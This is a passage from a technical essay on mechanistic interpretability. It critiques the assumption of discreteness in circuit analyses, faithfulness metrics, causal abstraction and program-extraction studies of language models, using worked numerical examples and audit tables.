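They then trained SAEs of five types on Llama 3.1 8B, with 64 to 256 active features in most of them. None of the types captured the curves compactly. Rebuilding a curve well took far more features than it had dimensions, and the features were a mixture of shared and local ones. On the curve for years, some features responded to a decade and others to the final digit, so that they became active once every ten years. (The written form of a year repeats its last digit in the same way, so these features may partly reflect the text.)

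A worked example shows why tiling can make a continuous variable look discrete. Suppose ten features tile a temperature scale from 0 to 90 °F, with centres at 0, 10, 20 and so on. Each has strength 1 at its centre and falls in a straight line to 0 at the neighbouring centres:

strength = max(0, 1 − |t − centre| / 10)

At 63 °F, the feature centred at 60 has strength 0.7, the feature centred at 70 has strength 0.3, and the other eight are off. The exact temperature is the weighted average, 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 70 = 63.

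Someone who inspected these features one at a time would probably see ten on/off switches. The feature centred at 60 is off over more than three quarters of the scale, and its strongest examples are all close to 60 degrees, so it would be labelled something like "about 60 °F". But if every active feature is set to the same strength, all temperatures from 61 to 69 produce the same pattern, with 60 and 70 both on, and the best estimate for any of them is 65. This would hardly affect a model that had to choose between "warm" and "freezing", but a model converting 63 °F to Celsius would output 18 instead of 17. The features are approximately discrete for the first task but not for the second.

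The overlap also affects how to run a substitution test. If a researcher rounds only the feature centred at 60, the feature centred at 70 still has strength 0.3, so the two together still identify 63 degrees. Testing one feature at a time could therefore suggest that none of the strengths matter. The researcher has to round all the features on the curve together, which requires knowing which features belong to it.

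Such groups are difficult to find. Engels and colleagues grouped features by the similarity of their directions, but features on distant parts of a curve can point in very different directions. Bhalla and colleagues had more success grouping features by which ones are active together and which exclude one another. Their method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for the degree of measurement error in scientific writing. They still describe the method as unreliable because many features take part in several concepts.

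The real features for character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku look much like those in the worked example. Ten features cover counts up to 150, each active over a stretch of the line, and usually two or three are active at once. Interpolating between them closely reproduces the averages for all 150 counts, with slight kinks near each feature's own direction. Gurnee and colleagues first met these features as separate nodes in a diagram of the model's computation, where one seemed to respond to counts of 35–55 and another to 45–65. They call the extra pieces a "complexity tax" on the explanation. Describing the computation as the rotation of one curve against another is much simpler, but finding that description took the researchers a lot of time and was feasible because they already knew which quantity to look for.

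## The discreteness assumption in circuit explanations

Gurnee and colleagues first encountered their character-count features as nodes in a circuit diagram. In such a diagram, each part of the network is either present or absent, and most parts have a short label describing their function. The network itself computes with real numbers, so the researcher has to turn continuous values into yes-or-no choices to draw the diagram. This is often harmless, but sometimes it amounts to assuming that the network works in discrete steps.

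### How researchers find a circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the most studied circuit in a language model. The circuit explains how GPT-2 Small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The missing word, "Mary", is the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification (IOI). Across 100,000 sentences, the model scored the correct name an average of 3.56 higher than the other name, and the correct name had the higher score 99.3% of the time.

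The team began the search by pairing each sentence with a counterpart that had the same grammar but three unrelated names, so that no name occurred twice and no answer was correct. They then ran the model on the original sentence, but replaced one attention head's output with its value on the counterpart and let the change travel only along chosen connections. If the score difference between the two names shrank, the head was passing on information needed for the task. The team first found the heads that affect the output directly, then the heads that those depend on, working back towards the input.

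The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, grouped into seven classes. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has already occurred. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) reduce the attention that later heads pay to "John", and name mover heads copy the remaining name to the output. The circuit also specifies the tokens at which each head matters. To test the circuit, the team replaced the output of every attention head outside it with that head's average over the three-name sentences. This is called mean ablation, and it removes whatever varies with the names but keeps whatever is constant, such as the fact that a head outputs a name at all. The trimmed network kept 87% of the score difference, and this percentage is called the circuit's faithfulness.

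The explanation here treats something continuous as binary at four points. The paired prompts differ in whether a name occurs twice, with no case in between. Each head is counted as either in the circuit or out of it, although heads' effects vary in size. Ablating a head removes everything in its output that varies with the names, rather than only part of it. Finally, a label such as "name mover" presents a tendency as a fixed function. On average, these heads put 59% of their attention on the correct name, and the more attention they give a name, the more they raise its score.

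The choice of prompts, the cut-off and the ablation are parts of the experiment that would work equally well on a network without switches, so a clean result is no evidence of switches. But if "S-inhibition" means a step that either happens or doesn't, using that label assumes that the network computes in discrete steps.

### How the threshold changes the circuit

Suppose a model's score difference is 4.0, and seven heads produce it by simple addition:

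| Head | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | +1.5 | +1.1 | +0.8 | +0.5 | +0.4 | +0.3 | −0.6 |

A researcher who keeps every head with an effect of at least 0.7 in either direction gets A, B and C. Together they produce a difference of 3.4, so the circuit's faithfulness is 85%. Lowering the threshold to 0.45 adds D and G but reduces faithfulness to 82.5%. The larger circuit also needs a different explanation, because head G works against the correct answer. If three effects were large and four were close to zero, any threshold between the two groups would give the same circuit. Here the sizes run from 0.3 to 1.5 in small steps, so the circuit's boundary depends on the threshold the researcher chooses.

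Something similar happened with IOI. The full circuit includes "negative name movers", which lower the correct name's score, and backup heads, which matter only after an ablation. Wang and colleagues also tried a smaller circuit without either group. The smaller circuit's score difference was within 0.1 of the whole model's, while the full circuit's was off by 0.46.

The larger circuit was preferred because of a completeness test, which removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and compared the results. When random heads or whole classes of heads were removed, the larger circuit stayed close to the model and the smaller one didn't. But a search for the most damaging combinations of heads found some where the larger circuit also failed, with its score difference departing from the model's by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original difference.

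In 2023 Arthur Conmy and colleagues automated the search for circuits with an algorithm called ACDC. As Miller, Chughtai and Saunders explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024), ACDC works backwards from the output and ablates each connection in turn. It keeps a connection only if removing it changes the output by more than a chosen threshold, so different thresholds can produce circuits of different sizes from the same network.

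### From a preserved score to an algorithm

Wang and colleagues describe the IOI circuit as an algorithm: find all the names, remove any that occur twice, and output the one that is left. Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, gives a general reason to look for algorithms. Olah compares a network's parameters to a compiled computer program, which a skilled engineer can turn back into readable steps. But a faithfulness of 87% shows only that certain heads are enough to preserve most of a score difference. To conclude that the network runs the algorithm, one needs four further premises:

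1. The score difference captures the behaviour.
2. The heads work in the trimmed network as they do in the intact one.
3. Each head does what its label says.
4. Each step matters only by whether it happens, not by how strongly.

The last premise is the discreteness assumption. All the others can be true without it.

### What faithfulness measures

The argument for using the score difference is that an IOI sentence has only two sensible answers, the two names. A circuit that preserves the difference between their scores preserves what decides the answer, and it can leave out the parts of the model that handle grammar or anything else that affects both names equally.

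But the figure depends heavily on how one measures it. Miller and colleagues list six choices, including what to put in place of an ablated activation and whether to replace a head's output everywhere or only along certain connections. No two of the seven earlier studies they compare made all the same choices. When they varied the method for the IOI circuit, faithfulness could fall below 0%, where the trimmed network scores the wrong name higher than the right one, or rise above 100%, where the right name's lead is larger than in the whole model. The method that best matches Wang and colleagues' specification of the circuit, which ablates individual connections at particular tokens, gave a median well over 100%.

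The order of averaging also affects the faithfulness percentage. Suppose the score difference on one prompt is 4 in the model and 3 in the circuit, and on another prompt it is 0.1 in the model and 0.5 in the circuit. Averaging the differences first gives 3.5/4.1, or 85%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 500%, which average to 288%. Wang and colleagues averaged the differences first. Miller and colleagues found that calculating the percentages first gives much higher figures, and that faithfulness on single prompts sometimes reaches tens of thousands of percent. The 87% is therefore a poor guide to how well the circuit matches the model on any one prompt.

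Some of this variation has a good explanation. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny hand-built transformer that computes what fraction of the characters so far are x's. The later part of the network uses one of its connections only for the tokens' positions, which are the same in every prompt. Replacing the connection's value with its value from another prompt therefore changes nothing, and the connection is left out of the circuit. Replacing it with zero removes the position information, so the circuit must include the connection. Miller and colleagues conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts is undefined until one specifies the ablation. For IOI, they recommend zero ablation to find what makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation to find what makes it choose one name over the other.

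*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) applied statistical tests to six published circuits. Three strict tests checked whether the circuit performs as well as the full model, whether the rest of the network retains any information about the task, and whether the circuit has unnecessary connections. Two hand-built circuits passed all three tests. The IOI circuit and the greater-than circuit from *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) failed all three. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's connections and about half of the greater-than circuit's with little effect on faithfulness.

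Failing the strict tests can mean very little, though. To pass the first, a circuit has to outperform the model on roughly 40% to 60% of prompts, so a circuit that scored 1% lower than the model every time would fail. Both circuits were also significantly more faithful than random sets of connections that made up 90% of the model, so they clearly correspond to something real in it, even if their boundaries aren't sharp.

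A preserved score may mean less in a larger model. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* suggests that destroying 95% of GPT-2's circuits might change its output a lot, while GPT-4 might still get many common predictions roughly right with only 5% of its circuits left. Although this is a conjecture, it is a reason not to apply the same faithfulness threshold to models of very different sizes.

### Self-repair after an ablation

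The trimmed network runs on averaged activations that never occur in normal use, so its heads might behave differently. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) defend mean ablation in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, arguing that unnatural activations should harm performance much more often than they help, so a circuit that still works is probably not an artefact. This is a good reply to the charge that ablation makes circuits look better than they are. It doesn't rule out that the researcher has missed parts of the circuit, because a network can compensate for a component it has lost.

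When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers at once, the score difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over their function. They named these heads "backup name movers".

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect in ordinary text. They measured how much each head directly adds to the score of the correct next token, then replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text. If a head adds 0.5 and its removal lowers the score by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found this self-repair across several model families and sizes. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes it overshot, so removing the head improved the prediction.

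Part of this effect doesn't involve any backup component. Before a transformer computes its token scores, it divides the residual stream by a factor S proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so the division leaves everything else slightly larger. If y is the token's original score, d is the head's direct contribution and S′ is the factor after removal, the score changes by about

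(S/S′ − 1)y − (S/S′)d

With y = 15, d = 0.5 and S/S′ = 1.02, the change is 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. A 2% change of scale therefore offsets more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for 30% of self-repair.

Self-repair looks more graded in Rushing and Nanda's results than the word "backup" implies, which suggests a spare part that switches on when the main one fails. Repair can stop short or overshoot, which wouldn't happen if a mechanism returned the score to a fixed level, and rescaling is a matter of degree. Self-repair also affects which parts are included in a circuit, since a head that contributes 0.5 may fall below the threshold if removing it lowers the score by only 0.2.

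Later work varies the amount of damage. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), on how models recover from corrupted inputs, tests three levels of corruption and ablates four, six or all eight of a layer's heads. Each ablated head spreads its attention evenly over the current token and all earlier ones. The paper calls this "mean ablation", but Wang and colleagues used that term for replacing a head's output with an average over other sentences, so two studies that report mean ablation may have used different methods.

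### Labels and steps

The labels in the IOI circuit have good support. Wang and colleagues calculated what a name mover would output if it paid full attention to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. If the model finds the answer by detecting which name occurs twice, as the labels imply, a second mention of the correct name should confuse it. The team tested this with passages in which John and Mary go to a store, the next sentence mentions that Mary had a good day, and the last one breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence mentioned John instead.

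The same experiment is hard to explain with the step-by-step algorithm, which removes every repeated name and so has nothing left to output when both names are repeated. The model still gave "Mary" the higher score 77% of the time, though the score difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23. One would expect this if inhibition varied in degree and "John" usually received more of it. However, Wang and colleagues say they don't fully understand the model's behaviour on these passages, and a discrete algorithm with an extra rule for ties might also fit the results. A direct test would scale the S-inhibition heads' output from zero to its normal strength in small steps and check whether attention to "John" falls gradually or all at once.

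The best defence of treating the steps as discrete covers only a narrow set of sentences and a coarse measure of behaviour. The defence is that degrees don't matter on the original sentences, where a name either occurs twice or doesn't, and the model picks the correct name 99.3% of the time. Even if every head works by degrees, an account with discrete steps would still correctly predict which of the two names scores higher, but it can't explain why the model gives the correct name a probability of only 49% on average.

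### Circuits as lists of parts

Many circuit researchers could reply that they don't need the discreteness assumption. Wang and colleagues define a circuit as a part of the network that is responsible for a behaviour. This definition doesn't specify how that part computes, so the output of every head in it could vary continuously. Researchers use a threshold to decide which heads to include in the circuit, but this doesn't imply that the heads themselves work like switches.

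This defence is correct, and it applies to most of what circuit studies establish. A list of parts is also useful on its own because it narrows down where to look and intervene. But the list alone predicts little about new inputs. The prediction that a second "Mary" would cause the model to make errors came from the account of what the heads do. Once a researcher relies on such an account, it matters how each step responds to values between those tested.

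A circuit explanation can also describe graded computation explicitly. Hanna and colleagues studied prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which GPT-2 Small should complete with a number above 32. In their circuit, attention heads pass on the start year, and the later MLPs raise the scores of the years after it. No single neuron can make this comparison, because each one only scales a fixed pattern of scores up or down. The summed outputs of the ten most important neurons in one MLP roughly compute greater-than, and including more neurons makes the result sharper.

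Their paired prompts were less graded than their explanation, because the counterpart of every prompt had the start year 01. Swapping 32 for 01 can show that a component carries information about the year, but not whether it distinguishes 32 from 33. The original prompts partly fill this gap. They covered every start year from 02 to 98, and the point at which the model's probabilities jump moved with the year. The activations for these years were also in order, like points on a curve. When the team removed the dimensions that contained this order, performance hardly changed, so the model may not depend on that order.

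### An audit of seven studies

The table lists what the researchers made discrete in seven prominent circuit studies, whether they tested intermediate values, and what any tests showed. The studies were hand-picked, so they can't be used to estimate how common any practice is. Miller and colleagues also compared seven studies, including some of the same ones, but they covered ablation methods and not tests of intermediate values.

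Four of the studies use smaller units than heads and MLPs. Samuel Marks and colleagues build "sparse feature circuits" from SAE features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, draw "attribution graphs" of how SAE-like features influence one another on a single prompt. Arora and colleagues trace circuits of individual MLP neurons. Each node in Gao and colleagues' circuits is a single number, such as one neuron's activation or one entry of the vector a layer reads from the residual stream.

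| Study | What the researchers made discrete | Test of intermediate values | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI (Wang and colleagues) | Repeated or unrelated names; heads in or out; named roles | Signals from the S-inhibition heads kept or inverted, with no values in between | Both the name and its position matter, position more |
| Greater-than (Hanna and colleagues) | Replacement year always 01; heads and MLPs in or out | 97 start years as inputs | The cut-off follows the start year; many neurons share the comparison |
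| ACDC (Conmy and colleagues) | Connections kept or cut at a threshold | Not part of the search | The circuit's size depends on the threshold |
| Sparse feature circuits (Marks and colleagues) | Singular or plural subjects; features in or out | Activations between the two prompts, averaged into one number | A total effect, which doesn't show whether the response is abrupt |
| Attribution graphs (Ameisen and colleagues) | Features off below a threshold; weaker nodes cut | Pushes along feature directions | Effects mostly agree with the graph, with some deviations |
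| Weight-sparse transformers (Gao and colleagues) | Nodes in or out; every activation reduced to two levels | Two-level substitution at every node | Often works, but the results are noisy and some nodes need more levels |
| Neuron circuits (Arora and colleagues) | Neurons in or out at a threshold; named groups | One neuron at nine strengths | The neuron can change most answers from the capital to the state |

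Marks and colleagues' method comes close to testing for switches without doing so. In a typical pair of prompts, "The parents" should lead to "are" and "The parent" to "is". As Arora and colleagues describe it, the method moves a feature's activation in steps from its value v′ on one prompt to its value v on the other. At each step it measures the slope, meaning how fast the score difference m changes with the activation. The feature's importance is the average slope times the distance, and by basic calculus

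(v − v′) × average slope = m(v) − m(v′)

The result depends only on the two ends. If one feature raises the score difference evenly from 0 to 2, and another has no effect until halfway and then raises it steeply to 2, both have an importance of 2. The separate slopes would distinguish them, since they would all be equal for the first feature and nearly all zero for the second. Researchers who use this method already calculate those slopes, so they could report them at almost no extra cost. (In practice they measure only a few, and Arora and colleagues used ten. A very abrupt jump could fall between two of these points, and the method would then rate a perfect switch as unimportant.)

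Attribution graphs make nearly the opposite assumption. Ameisen and colleagues hold attention patterns and normalisation fixed at their values on the prompt, so each feature's influence on the next is its activation times a constant weight. Doubling a feature's activation doubles its contribution, as long as the receiving feature stays above its own threshold. They also add correction terms that make the graph's output match the model's exactly on that prompt. Because these terms guarantee the match, it isn't evidence that the graph has the right mechanism, so the team relies on perturbation experiments instead. Since attention is fixed, the graph can't show why a head attended to one token rather than another, and that selection might well involve a discrete switch.

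The graphs still involve a cut-off. With the default settings, pruning removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by only 20%. The pruned graph can have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, and researchers then group similar features under a single label.

To rank neurons, Arora and colleagues also assume that effects are proportional to activations. For "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", they kept the 257 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that each accounted for at least 0.5% of the total score of the top five answers. From these, they chose 23 by hand and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of the groups changed the model's top answer. The sixth group, "state", is named for a step in the reasoning, but changing its activations did not change the top answer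 at any strength they report.

They then scaled one "say a capital" neuron from zero to twice its normal activation in steps of a quarter, on 50 questions. In most cases they could change the top answer from the capital to the state. This shows that the neuron affects the answer, but not that it works as a switch, as with the translation neuron for tense. The score difference between the capital and the state, such as "Austin" and "Texas", would be more informative if measured at each of the nine strengths for each question separately.

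### Rounding every node in a circuit

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI ran the most direct test of discreteness in the sample. They trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to zero, up to about 999 in 1,000. For each of 20 tasks with two possible answers, they then searched for the smallest set of nodes that kept the loss at a fixed target. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary network with the same overall loss. The circuit that selects a single or double quotation mark to end a string has 12 nodes and nine connections.

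To test whether the strength of a node's activation mattered, Gao and colleagues replaced every activation in the circuit at once with the nearer of two values. They report that this often worked, though the results were very noisy, and that it tended to work better in models with more total parameters. The conditions were favourable, since the models had few connections, the tasks had two answers, and the team chose each node's two values to limit the damage. Even so, two values didn't fit some nodes. One node took three values, for text outside a list, in a simple list and in a nested list, and the activations of some attention nodes grew steadily over the course of the text. Gao and colleagues list this as a limitation, because a full explanation of such a node has to cover how strongly it is active as well as when.

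The circuit for closing lists combines graded and discrete computation. The model must output one closing bracket for a simple list and two for a nested one. One attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far, which gives a graded measure of depth. A second head responds only if this measure exceeds a threshold. Suppose the measure is the share of tokens that are open brackets. With 20 tokens, a nested list with two open brackets gives 0.10 and a simple list with one gives 0.05, so a threshold of 0.075 separates them. With 40 tokens, the nested list also gives 0.05, so the model should wrongly close it with only one bracket.

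Gao and colleagues found this error when they made nested lists longer. The errors tracked the strength of the depth signal, and longer lists caused the same errors in ordinary transformers of similar ability. A label such as "detects nested lists" would be accurate for short lists but would not predict the failure on longer ones. The researchers could predict it because they had described the first step as an average and only the second as a switch.

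## The discreteness assumption in logical and algorithmic explanations

Gao and colleagues could predict their circuit's errors because they had described exactly what each step computes. Other researchers write the whole explanation as a computer program or a logical formula. The variables in these explanations usually have only a few values, such as true and false, so the researcher has to decide which activations count as each value.

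### Matching a program to a network

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, define when a program is a faithful description of a network. The researcher assigns each variable in the program a group of neurons, and a map translates the activations of that group into a value of the variable. The program is an abstraction of the network if it makes no difference whether one intervenes on the network and translates the result, or translates the intervention and carries it out in the program. With τ for the translation of states and ω for the translation of interventions, the condition is

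τ(network after i) = program after ω(i)

for every intervention i that has a counterpart in the program.

Geiger and colleagues introduce discreteness through a step they call a value merge, which turns many activations into one value. They borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird has learned to peck at anything red. Explaining a peck by saying that the target was crimson would be misleading, because the bird would also have pecked at scarlet. Merging all the reds into one value gives a better explanation, as long as the differences between them don't affect the bird.

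Researchers test a program with swaps called interchange interventions. They run the network on one input, but set the neurons for one variable to the activations they have on a second input. They then make the same swap in the program and compare its output with the network's. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the two outputs agree.

Geiger and colleagues use a program that takes four shapes and has two true-or-false variables. Y₁ is true if the first two shapes are the same, Y₂ is true if the last two are the same, and the output is true if Y₁ and Y₂ are equal. For "triangle, triangle, triangle, square", Y₁ is true and Y₂ is false, so the output is false. For "square, triangle, triangle, triangle", Y₁ is false. Copying this value of Y₁ into the first run makes both variables false, so the output becomes true.

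They also built a network by hand that matches the program on every swap. A simplified version, with one number per shape, makes it easier to see what the swaps test. Let a triangle be 1, a square 3 and a pentagon 4. The network computes the distance p between the first two numbers and the distance q between the last two, and outputs false if

|p − q| > 0.9(p + q)

Otherwise it outputs true. In the first run above, p = 0 and q = 2. Since 2 is greater than 1.8, the output is false. The swap sets p to 2, and since 0 is less than 3.6, the output becomes true, as the program predicts. The network matches the program on all 81 possible inputs and all 6,561 ways to copy Y₁ from one input to another.

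In these swaps, p is always 0, 1, 2 or 3. Suppose we add a slightly squashed triangle with the number 1.1. If the first two shapes are a normal triangle and a squashed one, p is 0.1. When the last two shapes are a triangle and a square, the output is false, so the network is treating the first pair as the same. When the last two are a square and a pentagon, the output is true, so the network is treating the same first pair as different. Neither value of Y₁ fits both cases. The perfect score did not reveal this because the map is defined only for activations that inputs in the analysis produce.

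The perfect score is still some evidence of discreteness. The network gives the same answer whether p is 1, 2 or 3, so merging those values into "different" is justified on the original inputs. But the score compares only final answers, and the network's confidence in them could vary with p.

### Maps that can match anything

A variable doesn't need to have its own neurons. Distributed alignment search rotates the activation vector and then swaps some of the rotated coordinates. Training finds the rotation that makes the most swaps match the program. A rotation is a linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows much more complicated maps.

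Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map is unrestricted, any network that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for that task. The proof assumes that the possible inputs form a list, which may be infinite, and that no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer. It also assumes that every layer has activations that lead to each possible output, and that the network has enough neurons in the right order to hold the algorithm's variables.

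If every input produces different activations, the activations uniquely identify the input. A sufficiently complicated map can therefore recover the input from them and compute the algorithm's variables. After a swap, it can choose activations that lead to whatever output the algorithm requires. The map itself then carries out the algorithm, so the match between network and algorithm is no evidence of how the network solves the task.

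Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on Pythia language models, using an indirect object identification task. Their algorithm had one true-or-false variable for the order of the two names. With a flexible map, the match was perfect on held-out swaps even in models with random weights, which can't do the task. With a linear map, the match came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and it improved during training roughly in step with the model's accuracy.

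The obvious reply is to restrict the maps. Sutter and colleagues found that a flexible map did badly on names that weren't in its training data, so requiring maps to work on new inputs rules out some false matches. They suggest linear maps where there is reason to think the network represents the variable linearly, but say there is no principled way to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that no pretrained large language model is known to represent a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do. Geiger and colleagues prefer to leave linearity out of the definition, because requiring it might rule out real structure.

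Restricting the map to rotations doesn't test for discreteness, because each swap still copies an exact real number. A substitution test would be stricter, because it would use one fixed activation for "true" and another for "false" in every intervention.

### A price-range task

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, applied a version of alignment search to Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters. The prompt gave a price range and a price between $0.00 and $9.99, and told the model to say yes only if the price was within the range. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. The team compared four programs:

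| Program's variable | Best share of swaps that matched |
|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 90% |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 86% |
| The midpoint of the range | 70% |
| The range as a single unit | 72% |

The programs that check the limits did much better than random rotations, which gave about 50% for the first two programs and 60% for the other two. The match for the lower limit also carried over from one price range to another. In an untrained model, the best match was 69%, barely above the 66% from always guessing the most common answer, and it fell to zero in the team's checks on changed prompts. These controls address much of the concern about maps that can match anything.

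These swaps don't show that the variable in Alpaca has only two values. Suppose the model instead stores how far the price is above the lower limit. On one prompt the range is $3.00 to $8.00 and the price is $2.00, so the stored value is −1.00 and the answer is no. On another prompt the price is $2.20 above the lower limit. Copying +2.20 into the first run changes the answer to yes, as does copying "true" into the program's true-or-false variable. A graded margin and a true-or-false variable therefore give the same answers under these swaps.

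The two less successful programs differed from the true-or-false ones both in having variables with many values and in representing different quantities, so their lower scores are weak evidence for true-or-false variables. None of the four programs used a graded margin. Some of the random prices must have been close to a limit, where the two hypotheses are easiest to tell apart, but the reported scores average over all prices. A better test would plot Alpaca's log-odds of "yes" against the distance from the limit.

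### Measuring how wrong a program is

None of these programs matched Alpaca on every swap, so by the exact definition none of them is an abstraction of it. Beckers and Halpern had already noted in *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) that mappings between levels of description are usually only approximately correct. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019), Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern replaced exact agreement with a measure of error. For each intervention and set of background conditions, they measure the distance between the detailed model's result, translated into the simple model's terms, and the simple model's prediction. The simple model is an approximate abstraction with error α if none of these distances exceeds α.

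This has the same worst-case form as the definition of approximate discreteness, which sets a bound ε for every input. Beckers and colleagues also give versions that average over the background conditions or measure how often the error exceeds a chosen size. These versions can give very different results. Suppose a true-or-false program predicts the probability of "yes" to within 0.01 for 98% of prices, but is off by 0.5 for the 2% closest to a limit. The average error is at most 0.02, the worst error is 0.5, and the chance of an error above 0.1 is 2%. Interchange intervention accuracy is cruder than any of these because it counts only whether the final answers agree.

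They also show that translating an approximation to a higher level can make it worse. If rounding changes the low-level states by at most α, the error in the high-level variables can be kα, where k depends on how much the translation magnifies small differences. The explanation can therefore have a large error even when the rounding error in the activations is small.

Beckers and colleagues argue that judging by the worst case can also be too strict. Someone who sets a room to 70°F doesn't worry that one corner might be superheated and the rest frozen. Activations that no input produces are arguably just as irrelevant, which is a good defence of swapping activations between real inputs. The defence fails if new inputs do produce those activations, as the squashed triangle did.

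### Logical formulas for neurons

Unlike programs, which describe how variables interact, a logical formula can describe what a single neuron responds to. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) first set a neuron's activation at each place in an image to 1 if it is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. They then search for a combination of labelled concepts, joined by AND, OR and NOT, that is true where the neuron's value is 1. The search starts with single concepts, keeps the ten best formulas, adds another concept to each, and repeats. A formula's score is the number of places where it is true and the neuron's value is 1, divided by the number where at least one of these holds.

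The threshold can determine which formula fits best. Suppose a neuron's activation is between 2 and 4 on boats, between 6 and 10 on ships, and zero elsewhere. With a threshold of 1, the best formula is "boat OR ship", and with a threshold of 5 it is "ship". Both formulas get a perfect score, but neither shows that the neuron responds more strongly to ships than to boats.

*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) addresses this by scoring formulas on activations between two thresholds, so the same neuron could be labeled "boat" in one range and "ship" in another. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) improves the search for the best formula, but it defines its scores for neurons that are already binary, so the single threshold is still in use.

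A formula, like a feature's label, describes only inputs. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out that the method does not show how much the neuron affects the network's output.

### Extracting programs from small networks

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that automatically turns small recurrent networks into Python code. Like methods that extract automata from recurrent networks, it looks for separate states, but it also looks for short formulas that connect them. The method first searches for the smallest network that does a task with perfect accuracy, then records the network's hidden states and tries to translate them into bits or whole numbers.

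In a network that adds binary numbers, 10,000 recorded states formed four tight clusters, which correspond to two bits, the output digit and the carry. The method then found a formula for each bit. For example, the new carry is 1 if at least two of the old carry and the two input digits are 1. The team proved that the extracted program correctly adds binary numbers of any length. The proof does not cover the network, whose states might drift on numbers longer than those tested.

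For whole numbers, the method looks for evenly spaced states. If the states are 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, all the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so the states stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5. Even spacing is weaker evidence of discreteness than the four clusters. A network that adds its last two inputs has evenly spaced states whenever its inputs are whole numbers. Given 2.5 and 1, it would output 3.5, so the discrete states come from the data and the network does nothing to maintain them. Many of the solved tasks, such as adding the last few numbers or recalling an earlier one, are of this kind. A carry bit is different, because the network has to turn sums of 2 and 3 into the same value.

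The method solved 32 of 62 tasks. It failed on some of the others because noise blurred the states, and on others, such as finding the most frequent number so far, because the networks stored information in continuous variables. Michaud and colleagues report these failures and suggest adding continuous variables to the extracted programs.

### Networks built to be discrete

Some transformers follow a program by design. In 2023, David Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, which converts programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to attention heads and MLPs. That year, Dan Friedman and colleagues introduced Transformer Programs, which learn from data but have a restricted architecture. Their attention heads read and write variables with a limited set of values, and each head attends to a single token. After training, researchers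 can automatically convert the whole network into Python.

These transformers match their programs by design, so, like the retrained codebook networks of Tamkin and colleagues, they are not evidence that ordinary transformers compute in discrete steps. By contrast, nobody designed Alpaca to use true-or-false variables, so Wu and colleagues had to look for them.

Even a compiled program doesn't have to be fully discrete. One of Tracr's standard examples computes a fraction that isn't limited to a few fixed values. This example does the same task as the hand-built transformer that Miller and colleagues examined.

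Networks with a known program are most useful for checking methods. If a method can't recover a program that Tracr has written into the weights, the method is flawed. Success is less informative, because the method may depend on tidy variables that ordinary networks don't have.

### An audit of seven studies

The table asks the same questions as the audit of circuit studies, again of a hand-picked sample.

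| Study | What the researchers made discrete | Test of intermediate values | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality network (Geiger and colleagues) | Distances between shapes, treated as same or different | None, since the map covers only activations that inputs produce | All swaps match |
| Price range (Wu and colleagues) | Price above or below a limit | Random prices, averaged into one score | Up to 90% of swaps match, but a graded margin could match too |
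| Flexible maps (Sutter and colleagues) | The order of two names | None, only swaps between real prompts | Even untrained models match perfectly |
| Neuron formulas (Mu and Andreas) | Activations above or below a threshold | Not part of the method | The formula can depend on the threshold |
| Program extraction (Michaud and colleagues) | Hidden states, translated into bits or whole numbers | A search for clusters and even spacing among all recorded states | 32 of 62 tasks solved; some networks use continuous variables |
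| Tracr (Lindner and colleagues) | The program's variables, by construction | Not needed to establish the program | The network follows the program, which can include fractions |
| Transformer Programs (Friedman and colleagues) | Variables and attention, through the architecture | Not needed, since the design excludes them | The network converts into code |

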